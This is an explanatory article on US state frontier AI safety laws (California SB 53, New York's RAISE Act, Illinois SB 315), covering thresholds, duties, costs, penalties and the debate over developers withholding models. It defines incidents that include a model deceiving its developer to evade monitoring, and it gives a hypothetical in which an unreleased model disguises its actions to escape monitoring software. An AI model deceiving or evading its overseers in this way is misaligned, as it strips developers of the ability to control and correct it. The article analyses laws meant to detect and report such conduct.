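# Would AI developers withhold their best models from states that regulate them? The dispute over state frontier AI safety laws

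## What the state laws require and what the dispute is about

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Opponents say such laws cost so much to obey that developers may withhold their most advanced products from a state's residents. Supporters answer that the laws' requirements are light and that the states' markets are too valuable to leave.

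Much of this disagreement depends on what the laws require of developers, and the three statutes share the same basic requirements. A company above certain thresholds must publish a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow that document, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the statutes requires official approval before a model is released.

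### State power, preemption and patchworks

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers and leaves the states a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. States can apply that power to companies headquartered elsewhere. An insurer in Connecticut that sells policies in Texas must follow Texas insurance law, and AI developers, whose services reach every state over the internet, are in much the same position. In the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That includes a San Francisco company's model if New Yorkers can use it. Withholding is a legally coherent response to such a law because the act doesn't cover a company that neither builds nor offers its model in New York.

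Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it happens when Congress writes it into a statute or a court finds a state rule incompatible with a federal one. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The act also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Congress had passed no comparable safety law when Illinois acted in July 2026. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing, as the Daily Herald reported.

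When states legislate and Congress does not, a national company may face a patchwork of state laws on one subject, with differing duties that it must meet all at once. How far the three AI laws form such a patchwork is disputed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard, meaning a rule that companies follow everywhere because separate practices would cost more. The firm reasons that developers will operate their models in those three states and nationwide. That may well be right, but it assumes that developers will not withhold models from those states.

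### The three laws and their dates

California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

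New York used the blueprint reluctantly. Its legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or to replace the entire text with California's. Under the compromise described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she would sign the original bill and the legislature would then amend it. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amendment brought New York's law closer to California's and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing. Commentary on the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore often describes duties that no longer exist.

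Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates Governor Pritzker's signature to July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which matches July 6.

Secondary sources disagree more seriously about when the duties begin. In New York, they begin on January 1, 2027, though the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* incorrectly gives July 1, 2027. The original act was to start 90 days after becoming law, but the amendment replaced that wording with the January date. Hochul's September announcement, covered in *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), also gave January 2027 as the start. Large developers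 must register by January 1 through a portal that the state opened on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The confusion over Illinois is more understandable because that law takes effect in two stages. The radio station Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but they moved it for only part of the law. Under the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual outside audit start on January 1, 2028. The provisions on release reports and incident reports have no later date, so they take effect with the act in 2027.

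| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 (amendment: March 27, 2026) | July 6, 2026 |
| Start of release and incident reports | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Start of framework duty | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

As of early December 2026, only California's law is binding, and any evidence of how developers behave under such a law covers less than a year.

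### Which developers and which risks the laws cover

The three statutes use the same two numerical thresholds, one for the model and one for the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Reaching that total would take 10,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, about 116 days without interruption. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The model must also be general-purpose, so a system that can only forecast the weather is not covered, however much computing went into it.

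Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts training one intending to cross the threshold, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, not only from AI, so a small laboratory counts as large if its parent company has enough revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

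The harm that the laws address is narrower than the phrase "AI safety" might suggest. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about by a listed route:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
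- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model (the statutes' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model).

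These statutes therefore don't cover many common complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software, chatbots that harm children, and lost jobs. States have passed or debated other laws on those issues. A general argument against state AI regulation may be strong against some of those laws but very weak against the three at issue here.

### The duties

The template's central requirement is a frontier AI framework, a published document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The statutes list ten topics the framework must cover. For instance, the developer must explain what thresholds it uses to decide that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model. It must also address the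 risks of using its own models internally.

Each developer, rather than the state, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards in its framework. It must then comply with that framework or face a civil penalty. This keeps officials out of technical decisions they are poorly placed to make, but it exposes a company with an ambitious framework to more legal risk than a company with a vague one. A developer can weaken its framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

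Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to fulfil their framework. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, so the requirement imposes no waiting period. Companies that already publish a system card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a new model, can put the information there. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

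Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to file a report under these provisions merely because a foreign intelligence service stole its most valuable model. Deception by a model can count without any injury, if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows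 a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The template also includes some smaller duties. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

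### One model, from training to release

Larkfield, an imagined company based in California, has $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and users in all fifty states. In March 2027 it begins training its first model above the threshold, planning to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Larkfield becomes a large frontier developer that day, because the definition includes the computing power a company intends to use as well as what it has already used. California's framework duty applies from then on. Larkfield must also register in New York and Illinois before it develops, deploys or operates the model in either state, even in part.

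By June, Larkfield's own engineers are using an early version to write code. No customer has access, but the framework must already cover internal use, and Larkfield sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks from that use. In July, during ordinary work, the model disguises its actions to evade the company's monitoring software. If the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, Larkfield has 15 days to report it to California, even though the model is unreleased and has hurt nobody.

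In August an outside laboratory tests the model. No release report is due yet, because access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. On September 15 Larkfield opens the model to the public and posts a system card the same morning. By then it also needs a framework that meets New York's requirements. The card can serve all three states, as long as the risk summaries are in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. In November Larkfield releases a substantially modified version and must publish another report. Illinois's own framework and annual audit requirements take effect in January 2028.

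Little in this calendar could delay the launch by itself. The burden is the work of producing the assessments and documents, and the legal risk of making public promises.

### Companies outside the thresholds

If Larkfield had $40 million in revenue, it would still be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to provide the basic release report and incident reports and be truthful in its statements about risk, but it would not need a framework or quarterly summaries. Only large developers face the civil penalties that state attorneys general can seek for breaches of these duties.

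The laws place no duties on other companies. They don't cover a bank with $50 billion in revenue that trains a document-reading model with 10^24 operations, because that is a hundredth of the threshold. They also don't cover a hospital that buys access to another company's frontier model, because the hospital hasn't trained a model. A firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with a modest amount of computing also seems to be outside the laws, since California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". That reading is open to some dispute because the original training run also counts toward the threshold. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

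California's legislators deliberately limited the law's scope this way, saying they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

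For now, the laws cover only a small group of companies. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, an account of the June 2025 bill, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as developers of frontier systems. That list predates New York's revenue test, but all five meet it, alone or with their affiliates. The prediction that "developers" will withhold their models is largely a prediction about these few companies.

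## What compliance costs a developer

The compliance burden of a law is the money, delay, disclosure and legal risk it imposes on a developer beyond what the developer would have taken on anyway. Suppose a company already spends 3,000 hours a year assessing catastrophic risks and writing up the results, and a new law raises that to 3,400. The law's burden is the extra 400 hours, plus any legal risk that comes from making a voluntary practice mandatory.

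The subtraction matters because the largest developers were already doing much of this work. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, describe published frontier AI frameworks as something major developers had "already voluntarily established", though not all of them disclosed enough. Anthropic wrote much the same in a letter supporting California's bill, and listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. The letter appears in the floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic isn't a neutral source, since it supported the bill. But the trade groups that opposed the bill, in a letter in the same analysis, mainly attacked its scope, penalties and handling of secrets, and did not object to the basic idea of publishing a framework.

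Work that a developer already does to satisfy other governments reduces the added cost of complying with a state law. In August 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors pointed out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that has written an assessment for the EU can reuse it in New York at little cost.

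The cost of a law also depends on what developers would do without it, and that can change. Anthropic warned in its letter that without a law, competition could tempt developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". If that is right, a statute that costs almost nothing today could cost a good deal in a few years, because companies would have to keep up work they would otherwise have dropped. Supporters' claims that the laws are cheap and that they prevent backsliding are therefore compatible, since the first describes the cost now and the second describes a later effect.

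### What each duty costs

Some costs are one-time, and others recur every year or with every model. Unlike a few kinds of regulation, such as age checks, the frontier laws don't create costs that rise with each additional user. A developer writes the same framework whether it has one million customers in Illinois or five million.

| Duty | States | Main cost | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | All three | Staff and lawyers' time; penalties for breaking it | Once, then a yearly review |
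| Release report | All three | Staff time | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Incident report | All three | Fast investigation and legal judgment | Each incident |
| Internal-use summary | All three | Staff time; sensitive information leaves the company | Normally every three months |
| Whistleblower protections | California, Illinois | Reporting channel; possible disputes with employees | Set up once, then continuous |
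| Registration and charge | New York, Illinois | Paperwork; a share of the state's costs | Filing every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois |
| Outside audit | Illinois | Auditor's fee; staff time; outsiders see secrets | Yearly from 2028 |

For a company that already has a framework, the extra work is mostly legal. Lawyers must check that it covers the required topics and that the company can keep each promise in it. The release report adds some work to each launch, but it delays a launch only if the report isn't finished when the model is ready.

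Incident reporting costs little in a year with few or no incidents, but a developer must have people available who can decide within 72 hours whether an event meets the definition. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, wrote jointly about SB 53 and complained that a company may not know all the facts even within California's 15 days. New York and Illinois partly address this by counting the time only from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and by letting it amend the report later.

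The quarterly summaries are the clearest example of how disclosure can harm a developer. The three groups warned that California's emergency office would hold material that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal. Exempting the summaries from public-records requests doesn't protect them from hackers. New York's act requires its office to protect the reports and limit access to authorized staff, but a developer still has to trust the state's security as well as its own.

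The groups also disliked having to justify redactions in published documents, and would have preferred no duty to disclose confidential information at all. The enacted laws give developers a broad right to redact, so the remaining burden is explaining each redaction, which may also hint to competitors at what was removed.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who report catastrophic risks or violations. In Illinois, according to the General Assembly's text, a large developer must run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. New York's final act has no whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState.

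### Audits and the charge for oversight

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit and the framework as among the most burdensome parts of the Illinois act. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, though a company that has just become large has 90 days before the duty applies. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, who are scarce and expensive.

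The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer therefore pays a fee, spends staff time answering questions, exposes some secrets, and has any failure put on the public record. No public estimate of the fee appears to exist.

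New York's amended statute does not require an audit, although much of the commentary attributes an audit duty to New York as well. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes a single audit when a developer first qualifies as large, while *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists an annual one. California's legislators removed an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, from SB 53 before they passed it.

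New York requires large developers to pay the full cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", and Illinois has a similar rule. Neither statute caps the charge or specifies whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on something like revenue. The money in New York will support the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire.

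California's fiscal analysis estimated that the emergency office's work under SB 53 would cost in the low millions of dollars a year, which the state pays from its general budget. If New York's office cost a similar amount, say $3 million a year, and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $600,000. Each developer's share could be much higher, since New York's office also registers developers and writes rules.

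### Penalties and lawsuits

California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These penalties apply to missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Illinois also penalizes missed audits. Operating without a current registration in New York or Illinois can cost a further $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charge.

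Older commentary often gives much larger penalty figures. California cut its maximum from $10 million while the bill was in the legislature, and New York's June 2025 bill set maximums of $10 million and $30 million. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, based penalties on a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

The three business groups objected that even $1 million is excessive for a "possible paperwork error", and asked for 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could seek a penalty. Their complaint fits the enacted laws fairly well, since the New York and Illinois texts contain no such grace period and a defective document is enough for a violation. But $1 million is the maximum, and an attorney general who sought the full amount for a clerical error would have to justify it under a severity standard.

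Private lawsuits are a smaller risk than some critics suggest. New York and Illinois rule out private suits for violations of their acts. California lets successful whistleblowers recover attorneys' fees, which makes it easier for an employee to bring a case. The New York and Illinois acts also carry an indirect risk beyond their penalties. They leave existing legal remedies in place, so someone injured by a model could try to use the developer's framework, or a critical audit report, as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. It is not known how often courts would accept such evidence.

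### The published estimates

California's official fiscal analysis counts only the state's costs and gives no estimate of what developers would spend on compliance. Besides the emergency office's costs, it lists possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for the Department of Technology and at least the low hundreds of thousands for the Department of Justice if it hires staff for enforcement.

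The only published estimate of the cost of complying with a state frontier law seems to come from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest first-year answer comes to about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage that California officials used in a study of privacy rules.

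This is weak evidence. Nobody has checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's records, and Rinehart himself stresses how uncertain the answers are, given how widely they vary. The draft also included annual audits, five-year testing records and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, none of which is in New York's amended act. And he asked for the total hours needed to comply, but the burden is only the work beyond what companies already did.

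The nearest official benchmark is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, under which companies training models with more than 10^26 operations would report every quarter on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). The average would be 333 hours a year each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. The department did not show how it reached 5,000. The executive order behind the proposal has since been rescinded.

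Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the Commerce Department that it had significantly underestimated the work. He also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found official paperwork estimates unreliable. One understated costs by as much as $270 million, and another overstated the time by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours for the Commerce rule and got 280, 380 and 1,140. He takes his results as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official average and another was close to it.

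The same article contains estimates in the billions of dollars, but those are for California privacy rules that could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, so they don't apply to the frontier laws.

There is therefore no sound estimate of what the enacted laws cost a developer. Both figures omit the Illinois audit, New York's charge, any delay, the value of disclosed information and the expected cost of penalties. Going by these figures, the paperwork seems modest for companies of this size. Even if the true amount were five times the top of Rinehart's range, the first-year work would occupy only about seven full-time employees. It is much harder to put an upper limit on the cost of the audit and the legal risk.

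### The case that the burden is heavy

Opponents argue that the serious burden comes from legal duties a developer cannot be sure of meeting, so hours of paperwork are the wrong measure. Much of their published case addresses New York's June 2025 bill, but the amendment removed many of the provisions they attacked.

That bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Reason Foundation objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the legislature had not defined the phrase with examples, metrics or probabilities, which left the attorney general to decide what it meant. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that generally favours regulation, also called some of the bill's key definitions overly broad or unclear. Governor Hochul largely agreed, criticizing the bill in her signing memorandum for imposing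 broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The objection was a good one, and the amendment met it by repealing the standard.

A developer must still judge whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", a vague standard, and a wrong judgment could leave an incident unreported. New York's office can also write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements, so a company can't know what the state will require in 2029. Spangler reported that Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The rulemaking section mentions reporting and publication but no technical safeguards, so a mandatory kill switch would probably need new legislation.

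The criticism of audits fits Illinois's law much better. TechNet's representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The statute calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety has no settled equivalent of accountants' rules. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) adds that the EU's code lets developers choose internal assessments instead of external ones, so an American state that required external audits would demand more than Europe does.

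But the auditor's task is narrower than these objections imply. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own safety framework, even if following that framework leaves a risky model on the market. Checking a company's conduct against its own written procedures is a familiar kind of audit. Wisor considers this narrow scope a weakness in the law, but it keeps the cost down. If the framework is vague, though, the auditor would still have few specific commitments to check and would have to interpret the rest.

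CCIA also objected to making developers answer for what other people do with their models. The June 2025 bill required safeguards against harm from third-party uses but gave no criteria for what would be adequate. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to run or alter and can't monitor every copy or withdraw one that someone misuses. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, predicted in *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* that large developers would stop releasing open models. Startups and researchers who build on those models would then lose access to them, even though the bill placed no duties on them directly. The coalition also objected that the bill covered some smaller models made by distillation, which is training on the outputs of a more capable model.

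The enacted New York law is much milder. It has no separate category for distilled models, and it doesn't make a developer liable for damage a stranger causes with an altered copy. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the model didn't materially contribute to it, and a developer can argue in court that someone else was responsible.

One gap remains for open-weight developers. The business groups asked California to state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model, and according to CCIA the law doesn't make this clear. Hochul announced in her memorandum that a New York developer reporting an incident with such a model could describe the limits of its knowledge, but the amended statute doesn't include that provision. An open-weight developer that learns of a disaster involving an altered copy would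 be wise to report it, and may have to do so with very incomplete information.

The three trade groups that wrote to California argued that SB 53 requires too little of smaller developers, since a company like China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model without being large. That argument concerns fairness and safety, and doesn't show that small firms carry a heavy burden. The AI Alliance also feared that foreign developers would escape the New York bill. The law as enacted covers them if they offer their models in the state, though collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

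### Holding back to stay below a threshold

A law with thresholds can impose costs on companies it never covers, if they limit their growth to stay below the thresholds. For a frontier developer, passing $500 million in revenue triggers most of the duties at once.

A company can profit from holding its revenue at $500 million to avoid the extra duties, but only within a narrow range. Suppose the duties cost it F million dollars a year, and it keeps a fraction m of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Staying at $500 million is worthwhile only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than 500 + F/m million dollars. If the duties cost $3 million and m is 20 percent, the limit is $515 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $515 million in about two weeks. Even if the duties cost $10 million, the limit would be only $550 million. The incentive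 is weakest for fast-growing companies, which are also the most likely to be near the limit. A small frontier developer that sells itself to a large company, however, takes on the full set of duties no matter how little it earns itself.

The computing threshold creates a sharper jump in duties for rich companies outside the AI industry. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue has no duties while its model stays at 9 × 10^25 operations, but takes on nearly all of them once the model passes 10^26. It might well stop short of that threshold or license someone else's model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against size tests of this sort. The business groups' letter quotes their warning that such tests could bring in established companies "simply exploring the use of AI" while missing small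 but influential developers.

Later training also counts toward the total, so a company just below the threshold might hesitate to train its model further, even to make it safer. The effect is probably small, since a company can leave some room below the threshold when it plans the original run. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend updating them, or replacing the measure itself, as the technology changes. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, including some whose models are no longer close to the frontier.

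## The argument that developers would withhold their models

Opponents of state regulation first warned that developers would withhold their models in 2024, before any of the three laws was enacted. They were arguing against SB 1047, a stricter California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession.

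Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, gave the best-known version of the warning in a letter to Wiener on August 7, 2024, published by the House Science Committee (2024). She saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She called this "not entirely speculative", since Meta had recently decided to keep some advanced models out of Europe. She also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, because the bill would make them liable for other people's misuse.

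Two weeks later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, endorsed Lofgren's warning in a letter from OpenAI (2024). He predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, but did not write that OpenAI would withhold anything. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that OpenAI had repeated Lofgren's claim without a mechanism or evidence. He also pointed out that the company was backing another California bill at the time, on labelling AI-generated content, so it can't have objected to every state rule on AI. Meta went a little further than OpenAI. ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener in its own letter that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to developing and deploying AI, which is a weaker claim than saying Meta would deploy nothing there.

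The AI Alliance (2025) gave a similar warning in June 2025, when New York's legislature was about to pass the RAISE Act. It wrote to legislative leaders that frontier laboratories would have to limit their research and business in the state, and that the bill would probably be a "de facto ban on the release of large open source models". IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* said the coalition, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, had indicated that New York would probably go without advanced models. That is broader than the coalition's letter, whose specific predictions were about open models.

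The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* and ASIS International's *New York's RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* attributed the prediction only to unnamed critics. The Decoder added that OpenAI, Google and Meta had not commented publicly on the bill.

Predictions of withholding came mostly from a member of Congress, trade groups and anonymous critics. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it would keep a particular model from Californians or New Yorkers because of either bill. This is only weak evidence about the companies' intentions, because a company planning to withdraw might not want to anger its customers by announcing it early.

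### What counts as withholding

Withholding means choosing not to offer a product, a model or a feature to people in one place while offering it elsewhere. It can take several forms, which differ in how much residents lose and how much the developer saves. The table shows how each form would apply to New York's act.

| Form | What New Yorkers lose | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the state | All of the company's products | All duties, if it also does no development there |
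| Blocking one model | Usually the newest model | The duties specific to that model |
| Delaying a release | Weeks or months of access | Nothing permanent; the duties start later |
| Removing a feature | Part of a product | Almost nothing, because coverage depends on training |
| Restricting an open-weight licence | Permission to use the model, though not the practical ability | Unclear |

Withholding one model frees a developer from only some of its obligations. If a developer keeps its newest frontier model out of New York but still sells last year's frontier model there, it must still register, maintain a framework and pay its share of the state's oversight costs. It avoids the release report and any incident reports for the new model, along with the risk of penalties connected to them.

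Of the ways to withhold a model, the AI Alliance described a licence restriction most concretely. It predicted that providers of free open models would "prohibit New York companies from using their models". A developer could do this by adding a sentence to its licence. Anyone in New York could still download the weights, so the ban would mainly affect businesses that read and obey licences. The ban also might not take the model outside the act, which also covers models operating in the state, because some New Yorkers might run it in breach of the licence.

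Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about whether companies would move their offices or research, rather than whether they would withhold their models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" (Lovely, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Chamber of Progress, a trade group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would flee and take their tax revenue with them. OpenAI reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices (The Digital Insider, *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*).

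A company that moves to Texas takes jobs and tax revenue out of California but can still serve Californians, while one that withholds its model denies them the product even if it stays in San Francisco. Lofgren made both predictions in one sentence, and the bill's supporters often answered only the one about relocation. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, quoted the Berkeley scholar AnnaLee Saxenian, who expected Silicon Valley to survive "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". She may be right, but her point is about where engineers work and has little bearing on which models Californians can use.

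### The premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. To show that a safety law would leave a state's residents worse off because of withholding, they need five premises:

1. The law adds cost or legal risk to offering a model.
2. A developer can avoid that cost or risk by withholding the model from the state.
3. The developer saves more by withholding than it loses.
4. Rivals would not fill the gap.
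5. Residents would lose more from the missing models than they gain from the law's protection.

In a letter about New York's June 2025 bill, the trade association CCIA (2025) gave the best support for the claim of added risk. It compared the bill's liability for third-party uses to blaming an engine's maker when a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes. Companies normally handle such risks by contract, but the bill also barred developers from making users accept liability as a condition of use. Unlike companies selling closed models, open-source developers often have no direct dealings with their users, and CCIA argued that they can't function without the liability releases common in open licences.

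This argument was serious for an open-weight developer facing that bill. Giving a model away brings in little or no money per user, so even a small chance of a large judgment could outweigh the benefit of letting New Yorkers use it. The amendment removed most of the basis for the argument. The ordinary compliance burden remains, and the Illinois audit is its least predictable part.

Whether a developer would save more than it lost by withdrawing from a state depends mostly on the size of the state's market. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, considered withdrawal unlikely because New York has the third-largest economy of any state.

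### When withholding gets a developer out of a law

A state law can apply to a developer because the developer offers a model to residents, develops the model in the state, or does business there. Withholding the model removes only the first of these grounds.

Wiener, who authored SB 1047, told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a company could escape the bill only by doing no business at all in California. On that reading, a company that withheld one model but sold anything else to Californians would still have been covered. Lofgren's scenario would therefore have required a company to leave what was then the world's fifth-largest economy entirely.

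New York's test is narrower, covering only frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating in the state. A company can do a lot of other business there without bringing a model under the act. Law firms sometimes describe the test more loosely. Morrison Foerster, for example, addressed its advice to companies that "do business in New York" and develop foundation models. The narrower statutory test gives the withholding argument a better legal basis against New York's law than it had against the California bill where it began. Illinois ties its registration requirement to the same three activities.

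California's SB 53 has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, and its definition of deployment isn't limited to users in California. How far the state can enforce the law against companies based elsewhere is a constitutional question, but the wording matters a great deal to companies based in the state.

If Larkfield, the imagined California developer with users in all fifty states, blocked every Californian from its new model, it would lose its home market without saving anything on compliance. It would still be training a frontier model in California, so it would still have to publish a framework and report incidents. It would also owe a release report when it made the model available to people in Texas.

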